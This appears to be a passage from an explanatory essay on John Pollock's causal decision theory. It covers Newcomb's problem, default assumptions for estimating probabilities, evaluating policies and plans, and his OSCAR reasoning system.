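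Pollock's objective probabilities also depend on evidence. In the smoking example, a craving for cigarettes can raise the agent's probability of having the gene from 0.2 to 0.6, although the agent's genes haven't changed. The probability is objective in that the evidence and the statistics determine it, so two agents with the same evidence should agree. Many Bayesians would allow them to differ.

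### The dispute with evidential decision theory

Newcomb's problem shows what changes when we hold earlier facts fixed. Ordinary conditional probabilities favor taking one box. With the 90 per cent predictor, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking one box and $101,000 for taking both. With the 99 per cent predictor in Price's *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011), it is $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

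Pollock's theory uses a single probability, p, that the million is in the opaque box. Taking that box alone is worth $1,000,000 × p, and taking both is worth $1,000,000 × p + $1,000. The value of p depends on what the agent was likely to do. These figures assume the 90 per cent predictor:

| Earlier probability of taking one box | Probability of the million | One box | Both boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
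| 0.05 | 0.14 | $140,000 | $141,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 | $860,000 | $861,000 |

An evidential theorist accepts the arithmetic but objects to using the same p for both acts. Someone who takes one box has learned something about the contents, and the evidential theorist thinks it perverse to ignore that information.

In *A Resource-Bounded Agent Addresses the Newcomb Problem* (2010), Pollock argued for a form of causal decision theory by asking how the predictor makes the prediction. He thought other attempts to complete the standard arguments relied on incorrect principles of rational choice.

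The method could matter because the same figure of 90 per cent can arise from different causal structures. If the predictor scanned the agent's brain last week, the scanned brain state influences both the forecast and the choice, much as the gene influences both smoking and cancer. If the predictor cheats by filling the box after watching the agent choose, the contents result from the choice, and the agent should take one box. The paper seems to have had little direct influence on the debate. Its PhilArchive page lists two works that cite it, Jack Spencer and Ian Wells's *Why Take Both Boxes?* (2019) and the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on causal decision theory.

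Lewis thought the greater wealth of people who take one box did not settle which choice is rational, because the predictor had "richly pre-rewarded" them before they chose. Causal theorists hold that taking both boxes is better even if the predictor is infallible. Lewis accepted that his opponents could consistently disagree, and he called the result a standoff.

*Two-boxing is irrational* argues from what the agent rationally believes before forming a decision, which is that taking one box will almost certainly bring more money than taking both. Causal theorists can grant this because, in Lewis's terms, the belief is about what *will* be the case if the agent takes one box, while they base choices on what *would* be the case if the agent did.

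Price proposes a compromise in which an agent's causal beliefs must fit the evidence the agent would use in choosing. If the correlation between act and prediction seems supernatural enough, we should conclude that causation is working abnormally and take one box. In more realistic cases, such as the smoking gene, the agent should follow the causal theorists. Pollock couldn't adopt this proposal without giving up his reliance on dates, because it would let a present choice count as affecting an earlier prediction.

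More recent arguments have favored causal decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Nielsen (2024) for a proof that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. Newcomb's problem illustrates the difficulty for evidential decision theory. Suppose the agent can look inside the opaque box for free before choosing. Even an evidential theorist who looks will then take both boxes, because she knows what they contain. The predictor will probably have foreseen this and left the opaque box empty. The evidential theorist therefore expects $101,000 from looking and $900,000 from not looking, and would pay a great deal not to look. A causal theorist takes both boxes either way, so she loses nothing by looking. The encyclopedia also cites Bacon (2022), who shows that only causal decision theory maximizes the expectation of an act's actual value. An evidential theorist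 may not agree that this is the quantity to maximize.

Causal theorists have been arguing about how to interpret their theory. Brian Hedden (2023) points out that choosing the act with the best effects differs from choosing the act that would have the best outcome. Suppose an agent can press a button that sets off a bomb one second before a timer would. Pressing the button causes the explosion and refraining doesn't, but the bomb explodes either way. Hedden thinks agents should choose by outcome, and proposes the name "counterfactual decision theory". Gallow replies that the founders of causal decision theory always meant this, and that even Skyrms accepted a version of his theory stated in conditionals.

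Pollock writes that an action's consequences should be "its causal consequences", wording that is closer to the view Hedden rejects. But Pollock's formula gives the explosion a probability of one whether or not the agent presses the button, so it doesn't count the explosion against pressing.

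## Whether a limited agent could compute and use causal probabilities

No real agent could apply Pollock's definition as it stands, because it requires summing over complete world-states. Just three hundred yes-or-no facts, far fewer than a person takes into account, can combine in 2^300 ways, or about 10^90, while Pollock estimates that the universe contains at most 10^85 elementary particles. Backgrounds limit the list to facts that bear on the outcome, but for cancer there may still be hundreds of them.

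### Shortening the sum

Theorem 2 in the 2003 working paper covers actions that give no evidence about the past. If PROB(B/A) = PROB(B) for every background B, then C-PROB_A(O) = PROB(O/A), because the two kinds of probability differ only in whether they weight each background by PROB(B) or by PROB(B/A). Flipping a light switch, for example, normally gives no evidence about whether the mains supply is on, so an agent can use the ordinary statistics for lamps and switches to estimate how likely the lamp is to light. Pollock thought most decisions were like this.

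Theorem 3 helps when an action is evidence about some background facts but not about others. Let B₀ stand for a way of filling in the facts we want to keep, and B* for a way of filling in the rest. If PROB(B*/B₀ & A) = PROB(B*/B₀) in every case, then

C-PROB_A(O) = Σ PROB(B₀) · PROB(O/A & B₀)

Pollock's example adds a second cause of cancer to the smoking case, growing up on a nuclear waste dump. Smoking is evidence of the gene. But among people with the gene, smokers are no more likely than abstainers to have grown up on a dump, and the same goes for people without it. The agent can then leave the dump out. These invented figures show why:

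| Background | Probability | Chance of cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Gene, dump | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Gene, no dump | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| No gene, dump | 0.08 | 0.32 |
| No gene, no dump | 0.72 | 0.02 |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0.14. An agent who has never heard of the dump gets the same figure from the earlier cancer rates, 0.5 with the gene and 0.05 without it. The dump greatly affects the risk of cancer, but those rates already include its effect, and smokers and abstainers are exposed to it equally often. If smokers were exposed to dumps more often, their cancer rates would be too high and the agent would need all four rows. With twenty more factors like the dump, there would be over four million backgrounds, and the theorem would still reduce them to two.

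Pollock also argues that causal probabilities can be easier to compute than ordinary ones. The agent starts with the earliest facts and works forward, and never has to revise an earlier probability because of a later event. But this assumes that the agent knows which facts are independent of its action and has probabilities for the others.

### Estimating the missing probabilities

The probability calculus rarely lets an agent derive an unknown probability from known ones. Pollock (2007), in *Probable Probabilities*, points out that if P has a probability of 0.7 and Q has a probability of 0.6, it follows only that the probability of both being true is between 0.3 and 0.6.

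People still manage to choose well, as one of Pollock's puzzles shows. There are 300 blocks on a table, each with a button that makes a robot arm try to remove it. Half the blocks are greasy. The arm always removes a dry block, but removes a greasy one only a tenth of the time. Each block removed earns $100, each push costs $2, and there is time for 300 pushes. Between pushes we may pay $1 to look at the table. Most people quickly see that they should push every button once and never look. After subtracting the $2, a first push earns $53 on average, while a second push for a block that stayed put earns only $8.

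Pollock found that most AI planners couldn't represent a problem that involved removing blocks from a table. In principle, the chance of removing a given block might depend on which others are still there, so a planner could need more than 2^300 probabilities. If we assume that the other blocks make no difference, it needs only a few. People assume this without noticing, and Pollock wanted to explain why they are justified in doing so.

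Pollock's explanation begins with direct inference, which applies general statistics to a particular case. The agent should find the narrowest class that includes the case and for which it knows the statistic, and use that statistic as the probability. A craving raised the smoker's probability of having the gene from 0.2 to 0.6 because people with cravings are a narrower class than people in general, and 60 per cent of them carry the gene. Pollock calls probabilities that depend on the agent's evidence in this way "mixed physical/epistemic probabilities".

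When an agent lacks the statistics it needs, it assumes independence until it learns otherwise. Pollock imagines a make of car whose door locks are defective with probability 0.3 if the car has power locks and came from a certain plant, and 0.01 otherwise. Of these cars, 85 per cent have power locks and 33 per cent came from the plant. The overall defect rate depends on how many cars have both features, which these figures don't determine. If the features are independent, the proportion with both is 0.85 times 0.33, or about 0.28, and the defect rate is about 0.09. Without that assumption, the rate could be anything from about 0.06 to 0.11.

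Pollock notes that people tend to apologise for making this assumption, but he thinks they don't need to. If one group contains 70 per cent of a very large population and another contains 60 per cent, then in nearly all the ways of picking the two groups, they overlap in about 42 per cent of the population, which is the figure that multiplying gives. The share of exceptions shrinks towards zero as the population grows. Pollock concludes that the assumption is correct with probability 1, and is therefore reasonable by default.

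This argument's weak point is that it counts every possible group equally, although the properties that matter to a decision are not random selections from a population. Smoking, cravings and the gene, for example, occur together because of the causal connections among them, and such cases are the reason we need causal probability.

According to the working paper, *Causal Probability* already derived a default rule from the principles of direct inference, which is to expect PROB(P/Q & R) to equal PROB(P/Q) unless there is a reason not to. An agent can use this rule to satisfy the conditions of Theorems 2 and 3. Someone who knows that smokers get cancer more often, but has never heard of the gene, will assume by default that smoking is independent of whatever earlier facts bear on cancer. Theorem 2 then makes the causal probability of cancer equal to the ordinary one, so they don't smoke.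 Pollock's agent therefore behaves like an evidential decision theorist about any correlation it can't yet explain. Abstaining is the wrong choice in this story, but it seems a sensible mistake, since an unexplained link between a habit and a disease is often a good reason to give up the habit.

The default rule also gives conflicting answers when an agent has two relevant pieces of evidence. Suppose that 60 per cent of people with Bernard's symptoms have a certain disease. The figure is 80 per cent for those who also test positive on one test, and 75 per cent for those who test positive on another. Bernard tests positive on both. Ignoring one result gives 0.8 and ignoring the other gives 0.75, when the two together ought to make the disease more likely than either does alone. In a 2008 paper on OSCAR, Pollock combines them with a formula in which r and s are the probabilities given each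 test and a is the probability before testing:

Y(r, s : a) = rs(1 − a) / [a(1 − r − s) + rs]

For Bernard this comes to 0.889. Bayes's theorem gives the same number if the tests are independent both among people who have the disease and among those who don't, so a Bayesian could accept the estimate and state the assumption. If both tests respond to the same harmless antibody, the second result adds little evidence and 0.889 is too high. Pollock would treat learning that they do as a defeater for the estimate.

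The formula is a special case of a broader result. Given any finite, consistent set of linear constraints on the probabilities in a problem, each remaining probability has a definite value that the agent can expect by default, and Pollock had an algorithm for computing it. The agent therefore does not need to store 2^300 numbers, though the algorithm may be too slow for large problems.

### Projectibility and defeat

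According to the MaRDI portal's review of *Causal Probability*, Pollock's system "hangs together nicely" but depends on a prior understanding of projectibility and of the conditions of defeat, which is likely to be a sticking point for many readers. In *The Logic of Projectibility*, Pollock defines conditions as projectible, roughly, when positive instances support generalisations about them. For example, seeing many green emeralds supports the claim that all emeralds are green. Every emerald examined so far also fits the description "green if examined by today, and otherwise blue", but nobody concludes that the emeralds not yet examined are blue.

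Direct inference needs a similar restriction. Consider the class of everyone who has the smoking gene, plus the agent. This class is narrower than the whole population, and nearly all its members have the gene, so the agent would have to conclude that it almost certainly has the gene. The class of everyone without the gene, plus the agent, would support the opposite conclusion. An agent has to rule out such artificial classes before it can use statistics. In his 1990 book *Nomic Probability and the Foundations of Induction*, Pollock traces the restriction on induction to the same requirement in his rules for accepting beliefs.

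The reviewer worries that a default assumption is only as good as the agent's ability to tell when it is defeated. For example, an agent that assumes two tests are independent must be able to recognise evidence that they are not.

Pollock's papers on OSCAR contain a reply. An agent can't learn any probabilities until it can reason from observations, so evolution or a designer must supply its basic rules of inference and many of the conditions that defeat them. The agent can then learn from experience where these rules are unreliable. On this view, an agent needs the right dispositions but doesn't need a definition of projectibility. I think this is a fair answer for human beings, who already have such dispositions.

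The designer of a robot still has to write down the defeating conditions, which Pollock conceded are often the hardest part to get right.

The objection also applies to Pollock's rivals, since anyone who learns chances from data needs some way to set aside artificial properties. Bayesians do this through their prior probabilities. The objection still limits what Pollock can claim for his definition. A designer who uses the definition need not give the machine an account of causal dependence, but must give it a way to identify which properties support induction.

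### Conditions and policies

An agent often has to evaluate an action on the supposition that something else is true. For a condition P that is settled before the action, Pollock defines conditional causal probability as

C-PROB_A(O/P) = Σ PROB(W/P) · PROB(O/A & W & P)

Learning P changes the weights of the earlier world-states, but performing the action still doesn't. For someone with a craving, the gene has a weight of 0.6, so the causal probability of cancer is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32, whether or not they smoke.

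The probability that P holds and O then results is

C-PROB_A(O and P) = PROB(P) × C-PROB_A(O/P)

The 2003 text appears to swap the symbols in this rule. The printed version uses the plain probability of the later state, which would leave out the action's effect on that state. With the order corrected, if a quarter of people have the craving, the causal probability of having the craving and getting cancer is 0.25 × 0.32 = 0.08.

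These definitions allow an agent to evaluate a policy of the form "do A if P", which means doing A if P is true and otherwise doing none of the alternatives. Pollock writes "nil" for doing none of them:

EV(A if P) = PROB(P) · EV(A/P) + PROB(not-P) · EV(nil/not-P)

The treatment described earlier is worth 25 to people with the gene and nothing to anyone else, and it has a disutility of 4. Taking it whether or not the agent has the gene adds 0.2 × 25 − 4 = 1 to the agent's expected value. If a free test will reveal whether the agent has the gene, the policy of taking it only if the gene is present adds 0.2 × 21 = 4.2.

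### When the agent cannot even try

Policies matter for ordinary actions too, because agents can fail to do what they choose. Pollock (2002), in *Rational Choice and Action Omnipotence*, imagines someone who would enjoy a film more than a book but can reach the cinema only by bus. This person thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a bus strike. The expected value of going to the film averages over what happens if the person goes, so it leaves out the chance of a strike.

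Decision analysts usually deal with this by evaluating *trying* to go. Pollock once accepted that solution because he thought an agent can always try. He gave it up because of cases like the following. Someone shows you a wooden block, burns it in an incinerator, and then asks you to paint it red. Nothing you could do would count as trying, because you believe the block is gone. If the burning was a trick that fooled you, you still can't try, though someone else could paint the block.

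Multiplying an action's expected value by the chance of success doesn't work either, because a failed attempt can still leave the agent worse off. A person who fails to shift a boulder with a pry bar may pull a muscle. So Pollock evaluates trying to perform the action, given that the agent can try.

The condition makes a difference in the case of the air raid. Suppose there is an even chance that earlier attacks have crippled the enemy. If they have, our aircraft will survive on the ground with probability 0.9, and a raid would succeed with probability 0.8. If they haven't, those probabilities are 0.3 and 0.2. The chance of being able to try the raid is therefore 0.6. If the aircraft survives, the probability that the enemy is crippled rises to 0.75, so the raid's chance of success is 0.65. Without the condition, the causal probability would be only 0.5, because the calculation would leave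 out the aircraft's survival as evidence that the enemy is crippled.

The agent must also allow for the chance that it can't try an act. Pollock's example shows why it is wrong simply to multiply the act's expected value by the probability that the agent can try it. Suppose you will get $10 whatever you do. Doing A brings another $10, but there is only a 50 per cent chance that you will be able to try it. Doing B brings another $1, and you can certainly do it. Multiplying A's total of $20 by one half gives $10, compared with $11 for B. B looks better only because this calculation leaves out the $10 you would still get if you couldn't try A.

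Pollock therefore discounts only what the attempt adds. Let A′ be the attempt to do A, and T the condition that the agent is able to make it. The expected utility of A is then

PROB(T) · [EV(A′/T) − EV(nil/T)]

This gives 0.5 × ($20 − $10) = $5 for A and $11 − $10 = $1 for B, so you should choose A. Pollock proves that ranking actions this way is the same as ranking policies of the form "try A if you can try A" by their expected values, which here are $15 for A and $11 for B. On his account, choosing an action amounts to adopting such a policy.

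### What the planner Buridan computes

When Pollock wrote, some AI programs already worked out the results of actions by moving forward in time. The best-known probabilistic planner then was Buridan, which Nicholas Kushmerick, Steve Hanks and Daniel Weld described in 1995. Buridan represents an action by a trigger, an effect, and the probability that the action will produce the effect when the trigger is true.

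Buridan's results are causal probabilities only if the triggers are backgrounds or contain them. If the description of smoking has a single trigger that is always true, Buridan uses the overall cancer rate among smokers, which was 0.32 in the earlier example. If the triggers are having the gene and lacking it, the result is the causal probability, 0.14. With a mixture of triggers, Pollock thought the number probably had no intuitive meaning. So a program can reason forward in time and still give the evidential answer if the person who wrote the action descriptions didn't know about the gene.

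### From actions to plans

Pollock's last change was to have the agent choose between plans instead of single actions. Suppose an agent has to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver in a one-ton truck. Each delivery is worth 10, each trip costs 1, and carrying both loads at once causes an expected 5 in damage. Taking both together is then worth 14, and taking either alone is worth 9. An agent that picks the best single action will overload the truck, although two separate trips would be worth 18. Taking the gold alone is rational only as part of a plan to make both trips.

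Pollock argues that an agent usually can't choose the plan with the highest expected utility because there isn't one. Suppose an office robot needs to deliver a document to either of two offices, and the first is slightly closer. Delivering to the second office and then recharging the battery may be worth more than just delivering to the first. Delivering to the first and then recharging is worth even more, and the robot could keep improving the plan by adding unrelated errands. Only a plan for the rest of the agent's life couldn't be improved this way, and no real agent could construct one.

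Pollock's alternative is locally global planning. The agent keeps a master plan, which combines everything it has decided to do, and looks for small changes to it. A change is rational if it raises the plan's expected utility. When the time comes to act, the agent follows the best plan it has found, and it keeps looking for improvements. Pollock distinguishes this from Herbert Simon's satisficing, in which an agent accepts any plan that reaches a set threshold and stops looking for a better one.

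Even evaluating a plan can take a lot of computation. If each of ten steps could occur under either of two background conditions, there are 1,024 possible courses of events. Pollock again relies on defaults. The agent assumes that a new plan will add its own expected utility to that of the master plan, then looks for interference between the two. For example, a plan to eat a sumptuous dinner loses much of its value if the master plan includes a pie-eating contest just beforehand. The agent can often resolve such a conflict by reordering or adding steps.

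The rule for accepting changes to a plan doesn't specify which changes to consider. An agent that has already decided to overload the truck gains nothing by adding a separate trip for the gold, and loses by only cancelling the overloaded trip. It improves its plan only if it thinks of cancelling that trip and adding two others as a single change. Pollock allows for such combined changes, but there are infinitely many to consider, and he calls his suggestions for directing the search "highly speculative".

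The work published in 2008 did not test causal probabilities in Pollock's OSCAR system. By then OSCAR had a working system of defeasible reasoning, with rules for perception, causation and the frame problem, and more recent rules for estimating probabilities. On a set of 212 problems, its theorem prover was on average 40 times as fast as Otter, a leading program. OSCAR could also construct plans by reasoning about them, but its planner, which Pollock rated as roughly equivalent to the 1992 program UCPOP, did not weigh probabilities and values.

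The planner that would do so had been a goal for years. Grantome lists an earlier grant to develop one within OSCAR. The OSCAR Project's website, where the code dates from August 2005, has slides and papers on the subject but no program. In 2008 Pollock was still designing and implementing the planner, and wrote that whether the approach would really work "remains to be seen".
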